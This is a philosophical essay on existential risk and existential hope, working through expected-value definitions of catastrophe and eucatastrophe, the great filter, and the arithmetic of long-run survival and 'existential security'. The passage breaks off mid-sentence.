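# Existential hope: what a civilisation would need after existential risk

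## What do existential risk and existential hope mean?

Existential hope is the chance of an event that would make humanity's long-term future far better than it had looked before. The term is a deliberate counterpart to existential risk, the chance of an event that would ruin that future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk in the early 2000s, and researchers have since applied it to nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord coined the term "existential hope" in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), a four-page technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. They were mainly trying to fix the definition of existential risk, and they arrived at the idea of existential hope while doing so.

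### Expected value, and the ways to lose a future

The repair uses expected value, a standard tool for comparing uncertain prospects. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) describes it as probability-weighted average value. To calculate it, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A lottery ticket with a one in a hundred chance of paying £500, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of £5, although no ticket ever pays £5. When the prospect is the future of humanity, the outcomes are whole histories, some short and some running for millions of years. Nobody can calculate this sum with confidence, but the concept is still useful because an event can clearly raise or lower the total even when nobody knows what the total is.

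Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. In an unrecoverable collapse, people survive but civilisation is permanently lost. Greaves gives the example of a nuclear war or pandemic whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced society. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation survives in a terrible form that no one can change, such as a worldwide totalitarian state with the technology to make itself permanent.

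These outcomes all involve lock-in, meaning that a state of affairs has become very hard to reverse. Ord describes the loss of humanity's potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures. Lock-in also distinguishes an existential catastrophe from a merely enormous one. A plague that killed half the world's people would be horrific, but if the survivors rebuilt within a few centuries, most of the long-term future would remain. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* notes that Bostrom and his co-editor Milan Ćirković use the looser term "global catastrophic risk" for harm of that size, whether or not anyone recovers.

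"Humanity" has a broad meaning here. A post written for Convergence Analysis, a research group, quotes Ord's explanation that the word includes any new kinds of moral agents that humans might give rise to, and that effects on other animals also count towards the value of the future.

### From extinction to expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord begin with the simplest definition, that an existential catastrophe is an event that ends the existence of our descendants. This definition is crisp and easy to understand, but they object to it with a scenario they call Example A. A totalitarian regime takes control of the earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, with no chance of escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that agriculture fails for decades and everyone dies. Under the extinction definition, the eruption is the catastrophe.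 Yet by then there was little left to lose, and once the regime was secure, something was bound to end humanity eventually. Cotton-Barratt and Ord want a definition that counts the takeover as the catastrophe.

Greaves also objects to defining existential risk by extinction. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, so the concern is premature extinction.

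The 2013 wording of Bostrom's definition already covers both prematurity and Example A. It defines a risk as existential if it could cause intelligent life from Earth to die out too early or to suffer a "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential" for developing in desirable ways. The regime in Example A destroys that potential on the day it takes power, so the definition correctly dates the catastrophe to that day.

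In Example B, the regime still takes over, but there is a slight chance that humanity will one day escape. It seems wrong to deny that this is an existential catastrophe, since people have the same reasons to prevent this takeover as the one in Example A. But calling it one becomes very odd if humanity does escape and recover, because then the loss was never permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord trace the problem to Bostrom's wording, which treats potential as something one either has or has lost, whereas they think it comes in degrees.

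Greaves considers whether the word "potential" can be saved by defining it as the value of the best future that is still possible. She then imagines a dictatorship with about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best future is still possible under that dictatorship, so by this definition humanity's potential has not fallen at all, which cannot be right. Good futures have become less probable, and a definition has to reflect that.

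Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". They give no figures for Example B, but invented ones can illustrate it. If a free future is worth 100, permanent life under the regime is worth 0, and the chance of escape after a takeover is 5%, then the expected value after a takeover is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 0 = 5.

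| Moment in Example B | Chance of a free future | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Before the takeover | 100% | 100 |
| Regime in power, slight chance of escape | 5% | 5 |
| If humanity escapes | 100% | 100 |
| If the last chance of escape disappears | 0% | 0 |

The takeover costs 95 of the 100 points and so counts as a catastrophe straight away, whatever happens afterwards. If the hope of escape later dies, that is a second existential catastrophe, because it removes everything that was left. It does so even though only 5 of the original 100 points go with it: the fraction is a fraction of what remained at the time. (The starting figure of 100 supposes that nobody had reason to expect a takeover. If there had been a one in ten chance of one all along, the starting value would have been 90.5, and the takeover would still have wiped out about 94% of it.)

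### What the definition leaves open

Three parts of this definition need care. One is "large fraction", which is vague. Greaves thinks the threshold could be 90%, but that 50% is also reasonable. A regime with a 30% chance of being overthrown, for example, causes a 70% loss, which is an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold but not at 90%. Greaves regards the vagueness as a virtue, because the everyday idea of an existential catastrophe is vague in the same way.

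Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" to mean whatever we care about and want in the world, and they leave its content to the reader's ethics. People with different moral views can therefore disagree about whether an event is an existential catastrophe, which they could not easily do about extinction. Anders Sandberg, their colleague at the institute, raises a more technical worry in *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*. If there is no upper limit to how good the future could be, its expected value may be infinite or undefined, and then "a large fraction" of it is meaningless. He suggests comparing the whole distribution of outcomes instead of the average. One prospect is worse than another if its chance of achieving at least a given level of value is never higher, and is lower for at least one level. By this test, an event that cut off all the best outcomes would be bad even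 if neither prospect had a defined average value.

The last is probability. Suppose astronomers discover a comet on course for the earth. Everyone's estimate of the future's value collapses, but the discovery has harmed nobody and may allow people to deflect the comet. If expected value depended on what people believed, the discovery would be an existential catastrophe, and people could avoid such catastrophes by not looking for threats. Cotton-Barratt and Ord specify objective probabilities to avoid this result. When asked what those are in the online discussion of his announcement of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt said he did not want to tie the definition to any one theory of them. He suggested that, for practical purposes, one could imagine the probabilities that a well-informed but not perfectly informed outsider would assign. Greaves leans towards another solution,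 which is to use the probabilities that the available evidence supports but count only what an event would cause, not what it would merely reveal.

This makes no difference in ordinary cases. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that the definitions mostly agree, and they advise people to say "extinction risk" wherever that will do, because everyone understands it. The expected-value definition is for stranger scenarios. Unlike the older definitions, it can also describe improvements, because expected value can go up.

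### Eucatastrophe

When humanity escapes in Example B, expected value jumps from 5 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this an existential eucatastrophe, an event that leaves "much more expected value after the event than before". The takeover is then a catastrophe, and the later escape is a eucatastrophe. This resolves the puzzle about permanence, because the takeover was as bad as it seemed at the time and the escape was a separate piece of good fortune.

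The word "eucatastrophe" comes from J. R. R. Tolkien's *On Fairy Stories*, an essay that began as a lecture in 1939. He joined the Greek prefix *eu-*, "good", to "catastrophe" in its classical sense of a sudden turn in a plot. He wanted a name for the opposite of tragedy, the "sudden joyous turn" near the end of a fairy tale when all had seemed lost. Verlyn Flieger, in a guide to the essay, stresses that the turn has its full effect only if the threat of disaster is imminent and believable. The threat matters in the expected-value calculation too, because a good outcome that is already likely adds little when it happens. If escape had been 95% likely, the expected value under the regime would have been 95, and the escape would have added only 5.

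Cotton-Barratt and Ord borrow the word "eucatastrophe" from Tolkien but change its meaning in one respect. Tolkien's eucatastrophe is a turn of miraculous grace, "never to be counted on to recur", and no character can plan for it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think that people should seek eucatastrophes, just as they should strive to avoid catastrophes.

### The great filter, and eucatastrophes in the past

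Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the earth has probably seen at least one existential eucatastrophe, the origin of life. They add multicellular life and intelligence as candidates "to the extent that they were not inevitable". More generally, they count passing any "great filter" as an existential eucatastrophe.

The phrase "the great filter" comes from the economist Robin Hanson. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) argues that because life on earth spreads into every niche it can reach, one would expect some advanced civilisation to have spread visibly across the stars by now, yet astronomers see no sign of one. He lists nine steps from lifeless matter to such an expansion: a suitable star system, reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present position, and the expansion itself. If no one has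 completed all nine, at least one step must be extremely improbable. The great filter is that step or set of steps.

Getting past a step counts as a eucatastrophe only if it was unlikely, because only then does it raise expected value enough. Suppose that what lies beyond the step is worth 100. If a planet has one chance in a thousand of getting past it, success raises the expected value from 0.1 to 100, a thousandfold gain. If the chance is 90%, success raises it only from 90 to 100, which is too small a gain to count as a eucatastrophe. Biologists and earth scientists dispute whether the past candidates were unlikely.

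Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether human evolution required any intrinsically improbable steps. All eight of the earlier lists of such steps that they compare include both the origin of life and the arrival of *Homo sapiens*, and four include complex animal bodies. They propose instead that each stage became possible once the earth's surface, above all its oxygen, had changed enough to permit it, and then followed without great luck. They present this as a testable rival to the older model, not a refutation of it. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, defends a version with two or three improbable steps, though not quite the ones that Cotton-Barratt and Ord chose. His better candidates are oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, which evolved only once,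 and perhaps the complex cell. He doubts that the origin of life was especially unlikely, given how early it appeared. He also notes that complex multicellular life arose several times independently, though he allows that the animal form may be a special case.

The origin of life is thus a weaker example than it looked in 2015. The definition still holds, since Cotton-Barratt and Ord had made their later candidates conditional on luck and said only that the value of the planet's future "may" have leapt when life began. But Hanson's argument implies, uncomfortably, that if there is a filter at all, then the easier the past steps were, the more of it lies ahead and the worse humanity's chances are. On that view, a world with few eucatastrophes behind it still has one to achieve. Mills and colleagues would resist this inference, because they think the filter depends on the model they are attacking.

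### From eucatastrophe to hope

Bostrom's terms could also describe all of this. He measures the future against the best that humanity could reach, so he already counts a failure to achieve a eucatastrophe as a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept the point but find it an unnatural way to talk. If life never arises on a planet where it might have, it is strange to call billions of years in which nothing happened a catastrophe. People think more easily about events than non-events, so the good events should have their own name.

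English has the word "risk" for the chance of something bad but no everyday word for the chance of something good, so Cotton-Barratt and Ord chose the term "existential hope" for the chance of something extremely good. They meant a probability, which people's actions can raise or lower, but the phrase has since come to mean an attitude towards the future as well.

They close by claiming that people are already working both to reduce existential risk and to increase existential hope. The first group identifies specific threats and tries to avert them, while the second tries to steer towards a world that is robustly prepared for whatever obstacles come. In his announcement, Cotton-Barratt named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, as an example of the first group, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, despite its name, as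 an example of the second. He added that if the Institute aimed to build a safe AI, it was pursuing hope as well. Greaves finds it unclear how robust preparation is supposed to be linked to eucatastrophe.

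## Is raising existential hope different from lowering existential risk?

If robust preparation is only another way of lowering risk, "existential hope" may be a new name for existing work on risk reduction. The philosopher Hilary Greaves addresses this question near the end of a paper that is mainly about defining existential catastrophe, and her answer depends on choices she makes earlier in the paper.

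Greaves defines an existential eucatastrophe as an event that brings about a large increase in expected value, "comparable to or greater than" the expected value that humanity's future already has. She measures this value against a scenario in which humanity dies out immediately but painlessly. The pleasures of distant aliens, who would exist either way, are therefore not counted, and "half the value" has a definite meaning without anyone having to decide what a universe of zero value would be like. She adds the industrial revolution to the past candidates, and her future candidates are the settlement of space, human enhancement and "friendly" advanced artificial intelligence.

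The two definitions are not quite symmetrical. Her preferred definition of a catastrophe requires the loss to be permanent, to exclude an admittedly unrealistic case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century and everything then returns to normal. With enough victims, expected value would fall as far as it would in an extinction, but the cases that worry people in practice depress the whole of the future. Her definition of a eucatastrophe does not require permanence, so a century of bliss for equally many people would qualify. This difference matters little, since the good events that people hope for are meant to last.

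### Causing a loss and learning of one

Greaves has more difficulty with the words "brings about". She works with evidential probabilities, meaning how likely something is given the evidence that a particular person has at a particular time. She starts from the probabilities before the event and asks how they would change if the event were added to the evidence. Waiting to see whether the probabilities get worse after the event would not work, because extinction leaves nobody to have evidence, and a dictatorship that hid its own permanence would never show up as a loss.

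The standard way to add it is conditioning. One discards every possible history in which the event does not happen and rescales the rest so that their probabilities again sum to one. An event C is then an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V given C) > α × [E(V) − E(V given X)]

where E(V) is expected value, X is immediate and painless extinction, and α is whatever counts as a large fraction, such as a half.

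In her test case, "Secret lock-in", a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and a resistance movement reasonably hopes to overthrow it. Only the regime's inner core knows that it has AI technology that makes its rule permanent. Later, humanity finds out. Most people would say that the takeover was the catastrophe and that the discovery was terrible news about it. Under conditioning, however, the discovery itself counts as an existential catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that a free future is worth 100 and a permanent dictatorship 0, and that the chance of lock-in is 10% on the evidence available before the discovery. Expected value is then 90. If the discovery is 99% reliable, conditioning on it cuts expected value to 1.

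Greaves thinks one could accept counting the discovery as a catastrophe. This need not misdirect anyone's efforts, because people probably cannot make the bad discovery less likely without also making it less likely that they find good news about the regime. She still prefers to avoid the result, using an operation called counterfactual imaging, which moves the probability of each history without the discovery to the histories that would result if the discovery happened, leaving earlier facts unchanged. People then learn of the lock-in in histories that have a secret one, and find convincing but misleading evidence of one in histories that have none. The chance of lock-in stays at 10% and expected value stays at 90, so the discovery does not count as a catastrophe.

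The distinction comes from decision theory, in particular Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone, or take it along with a second box that contains a small sum. A reliable predictor has put a fortune in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Taking it alone is excellent evidence that the fortune is there, but does not cause it to be there. Conditioning therefore favours taking one box, while imaging favours taking both. Philosophers still disagree about which is right, and Greaves says only that imaging "arguably" gives the better answer.

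Imaging gives the same result for the discovery of the comet and for the news that the universe is much smaller than we thought, a similar case that Carlsmith (2022) raises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* against definitions based on expected value. Likewise, if the resistance discovers that the regime was always fragile, the discovery is not itself a eucatastrophe, though it may help to cause one. If such discoveries counted, people could raise existential hope merely by looking for encouraging facts.

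Carlsmith also worries about how carefully someone must have thought before their estimate counts. He wants a claim like "I'm at 50% that this would be a catastrophe" to be a guess about what he would conclude after perhaps six months of reflection, not about his present opinion. Evidential probabilities partly address this worry because they depend on what the evidence supports rather than on anyone's mood, but this also makes them hard to know.

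They are awkward to apply to past events. If everyone has known since 2010 that a permanent dictatorship took over that year, by 2023 the takeover is already part of the evidence, and adding it changes nothing. Greaves suggests judging such an event by the evidence people had just before it. That works for a dictatorship but fits the origin of life badly, because nobody was there beforehand to have any evidence, so one would have to imagine an observer.

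Greaves's alternative is to use the objective chances found in theories above the level of fundamental physics. A fair coin has a one in two chance of landing heads even if physics is deterministic. In the same sense, John F. Kennedy could put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Such chances can change without anyone noticing, so a secret takeover lowers expected value on the day it happens, and the first living cell may have raised it. It is hard to say which theory's chances count, since chemistry, biology and political science describe the world at different levels. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities because they avoid this complication, but anyone who wants to count ancient eucatastrophes has some reason to prefer objective chances.

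### Why potential cannot replace expected value

Greaves argues that the "potential" in Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, properly understood, is just expected value. Her arguments also matter for hope, because the readings she rejects would leave little room for it.

One such reading defines potential as the value of the best future still possible. Greaves's example of a dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow already counts against it. A future that was impossible yesterday presumably cannot become possible today, so potential in this sense could never rise, and there could be no eucatastrophes. It may never fall either, since, as Greaves points out, even after extinction a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity down to the last atom. Excluding that possibility as not "realistic" would bring probabilities back into the definition, because "realistic" here can only mean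 "probable enough".

Another reading of humanity's potential, which both Ord and Carlsmith consider, is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible policy. This has some appeal, since a person's potential usually means what they could do if they tried. Greaves objects that many existential catastrophes are catastrophes precisely because humanity will not follow the best policy afterwards. A permanent dictatorship is one example, and this reading leaves it out. A society that learnt to make much wiser decisions would also gain little potential by this measure, because the measure already assumes the best decisions.

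### One change that lowers risk and raises hope

Greaves uses expected value to compare risk and hope directly. She imagines a proposition S about the future. The future is far better if S is true than if S is false, but even if S is false, it is far better than extinction. She gives no figures, so suppose the future is worth 100 if S is true, 10 if S is false, and 0 if humanity dies out now. Suppose also that a loss of more than half the current expected value is a catastrophe, and that a gain of more than half that value is large enough to be "comparable" and so a eucatastrophe.

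| Probability of S | Expected value now | If S turns out true | If S turns out false | Which labels apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5 | gain of 85.5 | loss of 4.5 | Eucatastrophe only |
| 50% | 55 | gain of 45 | loss of 45 | Both |
| 95% | 95.5 | gain of 4.5 | loss of 85.5 | Catastrophe only |

If S has a 50% chance of being true, either outcome changes expected value by 45, or about 82% of its initial value. It would be a eucatastrophe if S turned out to be true and a catastrophe if it turned out to be false, so making S more likely both lowers existential risk and raises existential hope.

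The overlap disappears when one outcome is already very likely. If S has a 95% chance, its arrival would add under 5% to expected value, whereas its failure would destroy about 90%, so only the word "risk" applies. If S has a 5% chance, only "hope" applies. Its failure would remove 4.5 of the 14.5 in expected value, or 31%, which is below the threshold, while its success would multiply expected value by almost seven.

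With these figures, both labels apply whenever the probability of S lies between about 11% and 63%. The width of that range depends on how much value a eucatastrophe must add, which Greaves leaves open. She mentions, crediting Ord, that one could instead require it to add many times the existing expected value. If it had to add at least four times that value, no change in S would count under both labels.

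The arithmetic is also a reason not to put too much weight on the labels. Raising the probability of S by one percentage point adds 0.9 to expected value whether the starting point is 5%, 50% or 95%. Someone deciding where to spend money should care about that gain and what the extra point costs.

### Failures that nobody would call events

Greaves gives another reason why raising existential hope can differ from lowering existential risk. We usually use the word "event" for something that happens at a particular time and place. Building the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet would be an event, but never building one would not be, because there is no day on which it would happen. One could therefore call the settlement of space an existential eucatastrophe without calling the failure to settle it a catastrophe, even if the same amount of value is at stake.

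Greaves describes this use of "event" as natural but not obligatory, and other writers are less strict. *The precipice*, as quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, counts anything that "simply locks in the current state" as an existential catastrophe, provided that humanity's potential greatly exceeds what it has now. Ord's example is an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress, which he compares to parents choosing not to educate their child. Nobody suffers at the time, but the long-term result may be terrible. Greaves can accept this example, because a decision is an event, and she agrees that an event that made settlement much less likely could be a catastrophe. Her exception covers only the case where humanity drifts and the good thing never happens, although nobody ruled it out.

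### When an action raises both

Because S is either true or false, any increase in one probability is a decrease in the other. Real choices can have more than two outcomes. A contributor to the online discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report imagined that an alien craft passed the solar system long ago looking for intelligent life, and that people have ten years left to call it back. The aliens might destroy the earth, or they might raise humanity to their level of civilisation.

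Suppose the future is worth 40 if nobody calls the aliens. If someone does call, the aliens are equally likely to attack, which makes the future worth 0, or to help, which makes it worth 100. Calling would raise expected value from 40 to 50, but it would also create a 50% chance of an existential catastrophe and a 50% chance of an existential eucatastrophe. Someone who cared only about lowering existential risk would stay silent, while someone who maximised expected value would call, at least if they trusted the figures. The two aims can therefore conflict in this example, unlike in the model with S.

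Another contributor to the same discussion thought that the language of hope might encourage conflict of a different kind. This person saw the creation of advanced AI as the main point of leverage over the future, and thought people should cooperate at that point on avoiding disaster rather than each pursue a "personal" eucatastrophe. Nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction, but people differ widely about what an excellent future would contain.

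### Is robust preparation only indirect risk reduction?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example of seeking existential hope is robust preparation for whatever obstacles come. Greaves replies that preparation is in principle neutral between raising hope and lowering risk. If the obstacles are further dangers of existential catastrophe, preparing for them is an indirect, general form of existential risk reduction.

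The 2015 report could be defended on the grounds that becoming well prepared is itself a eucatastrophe. Cotton-Barratt says something close to this in *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause*, a short companion post to the report. He describes pursuing existential hope as identifying something that would greatly improve the world's expected future and then trying to achieve it. One of his examples is government with a longer-term focus, and he allows that the benefit may come from lower existential risk once the world has such government.

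An example with invented figures supports his point. Suppose the future is worth 100 if humanity survives the dangers ahead, and humanity's chance of surviving them is 90% if it becomes well prepared and 30% if it doesn't. If it has a 10% chance of becoming well prepared, the expected value today is 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 30 = 36. Becoming well prepared would raise this to 90, a gain of 54, which is one and a half times the value already there. That satisfies Greaves's definition of a eucatastrophe, although the whole gain comes from a better chance of survival.

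So the reply partly succeeds. Preparation can bring about a eucatastrophe, but only if it amounts to a large and unlikely step. A programme that slightly reduced many risks would not qualify. Cotton-Barratt also concedes Greaves's main point, that the benefit is reduced risk. His other example is a change in society's values that makes it normal to care about avoiding suffering, and there too he says the benefit is that large-scale suffering becomes less likely.

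The remaining argument is about strategy. A reply in the discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report argued that focusing on risks draws too much attention to measures that tackle each risk directly, and that it would be better to aim for "a positive intermediate state". This is compatible with Greaves's model, because describing the same gain in expected value in different ways can lead people to different plans. But the argument depends on a claim about how people think, and nobody in the exchange offered evidence for it.

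Cotton-Barratt later took a stronger position in *Beyond Maxipok*, where he argues that avoiding existential risk is necessary but not sufficient for a good long-term outcome, and that helping the world towards a good process of reflection is a proper aim in its own right. "Maxipok" is Bostrom's rule that people who care impartially about the long term should prioritise reducing existential risk. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) also reject the rule in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They think it would be justified if likely futures were dichotomous in value, but that many actions can substantially improve the long-term future by means other than reducing existential risk.

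A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post that makes the same case, suggested that most lock-ins that predictably move us away from the best outcomes are already existential catastrophes under Bostrom's definition, because they would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been. If so, preventing them reduces existential risk, and the rule still holds. The commenter admitted exceptions, such as dividing the universe equally between a civilisation that would use its share well and one that would not. Half the value would remain, so the loss would be enormous but may not count as an existential catastrophe. Much of the dispute therefore depends on what "existential risk" covers. Existential hope clearly adds something if the term covers only extinction, but much less if it already covers every great loss of expected value, apart from long shots, drift and gambles like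 the call to the aliens.

### Are there any eucatastrophes to aim for?

None of this shows that any eucatastrophe is worth working on. Greaves asks whether any are at all plausible, how much anyone could do to make them more likely, and at what cost. She calls the question "somewhat open" and does not try to settle it.

Meeting both conditions is hard, as the suggestions from readers of *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause* show. One reader suggested whole brain emulation (running a human mind on a computer) and fully automating the work needed for a comfortable life. Another replied that these might do enormous good in the medium term, but that people would probably develop them eventually anyway, so their effect on the long-term future was unclear. They resemble S at 95%, where bringing it about adds little. The remedy is to look for something that will not happen by default,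 but such things may also be hard to influence.

Cotton-Barratt claims one practical advantage for his concept over the related idea of a trajectory change, a lasting shift in the course of civilisation that the philosopher Nick Beckstead discussed in his thesis. It is extremely hard to tell when the trajectory has changed, since nobody knows what the long-term future will look like, but people can have a much better idea of whether expectations have improved. Longer-term government is the sort of aim he had in mind. It is far from inevitable and people can work towards it now, but if its main benefit is safety, its value depends on how much risk it would leave.

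## How low must risk fall for a civilisation to be safe?

A civilisation that leaves an existential risk in place faces it again every century, so a risk that seems small in any one century can be fatal in the long run. Ord calls a state in which existential risk "is low and stays low" existential security. Reaching it is the first phase of his strategy for humanity, before any long reflection on what the future should contain.

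To become safe, humanity has to preserve its potential by getting through the immediate dangers, which Ord compares to fighting the latest fire. It also has to protect that potential by setting up lasting safeguards, so that fire never again poses a serious threat. Humanity can do this without foreseeing every future danger, provided that it takes new ones seriously as they arise.

For a civilisation to be safe, its total existential risk over all time has to be small. Ord describes this total as a budget that the generations share and cannot replenish. The risk does not have to reach zero, which he thinks is impossible.

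### Adding up the centuries

Suppose the risk is 1% in every century. The chance of surviving n centuries is then 0.99ⁿ, which falls to one half after 69 centuries and to about one in 23,000 after a thousand. An event with probability r per century takes an average of 1/r centuries to occur, so the average time to catastrophe is 100 centuries, compared with the roughly 2,000 centuries our species has already lasted.

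When an interviewer asked Ord in 2019 how low a sustainable risk would be, he considered one in a million per century. At that rate, humanity would last a million centuries on average, or 100 million years, but the earth should remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years. If it stays habitable for 500 million years, a civilisation with this risk has less than a 1% chance of lasting that long. To keep the total risk over the whole period to 1%, it would need a constant risk of about one in 500 million per century.

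Ord therefore prefers a risk that keeps falling. In his example, the risk is 1% in the first century and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on. The chance of surviving every century is 0.99 × 0.991 × 0.9919 × …, which never drops below about 90.46%.

More generally, let the risk start at r and let each century multiply it by q, a number below one. For a small risk x, the chance of survival 1 − x is very close to e^(−x), so multiplying the chances of survival amounts to adding up the risks in the exponent. The risks r + rq + rq² + … add up to r/(1 − q), which gives

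chance of never failing ≈ exp(−r/(1 − q)).

In Ord's example the risks add up to 0.1, and the formula gives a 90.5% chance of never failing. If the risk falls by only 1% each century, so that q = 0.99, the risks add up to 1 and the chance drops to about 37%. Ord suggested in 2019 that a very small percentage fall each century could be enough. That is right if the risk starts at one in a million, where a fall of 0.1% per century gives a 99.9% chance of never failing. If the risk starts at 1%, the same rate of fall gives a chance of about one in 22,000.

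Catastrophe can be certain in the end even if the risk per century falls towards zero. Suppose the risk in century n is 1%/n, so it is 1% in the first century, 0.5% in the second and 0.33% in the third. These risks add up to 1% of the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which has no upper limit because 1/3 and 1/4 together exceed a half, as do the next four terms, then the next eight, and so on. Since the total risk grows without limit, the chance of survival tends to zero.

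| Risk in century n | Risk in the 100th century | Sum of all the risks | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every century | 1% | Infinite | 0 |
| 1%/n | 0.01% | Infinite | 0 |
| Falls by a hundredth each century | 0.37% | 1 | 37% |
| Falls by a tenth each century | 0.00003% | 0.1 | 90.5% |
| 1%/n² | 0.0001% | 0.016 | 98.4% |

By the 100th century, risk is far lower under the 1%/n schedule than under the one that falls by a hundredth each century, though only the latter leaves any chance of lasting forever. Under the 1%/n schedule, humanity would still have an 87% chance of surviving a million centuries, and that chance would not fall to a half for about 10³⁰ centuries. This is close to safety for a civilisation that must end anyway when the last stars die. In practice, the starting level of risk matters more than whether humanity could last forever. If the risk were one in six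 in the first century and fell in the same way, the chance of surviving a million centuries would be only about 9%.

### One in six

In *The precipice*, Ord estimates a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Natural risks account for very little of this, together about one in 10,000 per century, which he estimates from the fossil record. He gives climate change and nuclear war one in 1,000 each, pandemics (chiefly engineered ones) one in 30, and AI with goals that conflict with ours one in ten. The total also includes dangers that nobody has thought of yet. He does not expect everyone who reads the evidence to reach the same numbers.

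If this century comes before his falling series, the overall chance of survival is 5/6 × 0.9046, or about 75%. That figure is high mostly because it assumes the risk drops from about 17% this century to 1% in the next. If the risk started at one in six and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never failing would be only about 17%. Ord's own estimate is lower than 75%. In 2020 he told the podcast host Pethokoukis, in *Is humanity prepared to handle catastrophic threats?*, that his best guess for humanity's chance of lasting as long as possible was about 50/50. Combined with a one in six risk this century, that implies roughly a 40% chance of a later catastrophe if humanity survives this century.

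Four years later, Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* reviewed the risks but gave no new figures. He had rounded his original estimates, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and thought that none had changed much. Climate risk was lower, partly because emissions were heading well below the worst projections and partly because scientists had narrowed the likely range for the warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Ord notes that people brought about the first improvement but only discovered the second, which is the same distinction that Greaves draws.

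He found that nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms-control treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026, and a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. The picture for pandemics was mixed: vaccines had arrived much faster than experts expected, but health institutions had performed poorly and researchers were still making pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. It was also mixed for AI, because governments had begun to take the danger seriously but the largest technology companies had begun to race each other.

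Other estimates vary widely. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes an AI safety researcher at Anthropic who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%, whereas Ord's estimate for AI was one in ten over a century. Harford also describes a project in which AI forecasters put the chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. The worst disasters in that project kill about a tenth of the world's people, far short of the end of humanity. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay republished in 2026, makes the more basic objection that no validated method supports such estimates, and that putting a number on a guess makes it seem more authoritative than it is.

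The objection is a good reason not to put much weight on the difference between one in six and one in ten. But the case for existential security holds even if the estimate is far off. If Ord's figure is ten times too high and the true risk is one in 60 per century, humanity would still last only 60 centuries on average unless the risk fell.

### The time of perils

Ord thinks that the present risk is high and that humanity may well last for as long as nature allows. These views are consistent only if the danger is temporary. This idea is called the "time of perils", a name that comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. He imagined that civilisations on many worlds almost overnight acquire the power to destroy themselves. In his account, some limit its use and reach safety, while the others perish.

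Ord points out that some work done now, such as building institutions or learning how existential risks arise, also reduces risk in many later centuries. The same effort in each century could therefore produce a lasting fall in risk. The number of new dangers may also be limited, especially if technology eventually reaches a ceiling.

The philosopher David Thorstad works out how much depends on this fall in *High risk, low reward*. He begins with a simple model, which he credits to Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value v, each carries the same risk r of extinction, and a century counts only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is then

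v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

With a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only 4v, the value of four centuries. With a risk of 0.1% per century, it is worth 999v.

Suppose someone eliminated this century's risk but left all later risks unchanged. Humanity would be sure of this century, worth v, and would then face the same prospect as before, worth v(1 − r)/r. The gain is v, whatever the level of risk. At a risk of 20%, the future's value rises from 4v to 5v. At 0.1%, it rises from 999v to 1,000v. Halving this century's risk is worth half of v, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

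A century of life for billions of people is an enormous benefit, and Thorstad allows that reducing existential risk may be well worth doing. He disputes the claim that reducing it has astronomical value, so great that even a tiny reduction outweighs almost anything else. In this model, reducing the risk by one trillionth is worth only one trillionth of the value of a century, and he suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

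People who think the risk is high might reply that the future will get better, or that today's work could reduce the risk in every century. Thorstad tests both replies, using v for the value of this century. If the nth century is worth n² times as much as this one and the risk is 20% per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 4.5v. At a risk of 0.02%, it is worth about five million v. If every century is worth the same and the risk starts at 20%, removing a tenth of the risk from every century adds only five-ninths of v. The gains are small at high risk because humanity probably won't survive to enjoy the later centuries.

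The result changes if the risk falls for good. Let the perilous period last N centuries with risk r, followed by a much lower risk s in every later century. A safe world is then worth v(1 − s)/s, and removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth

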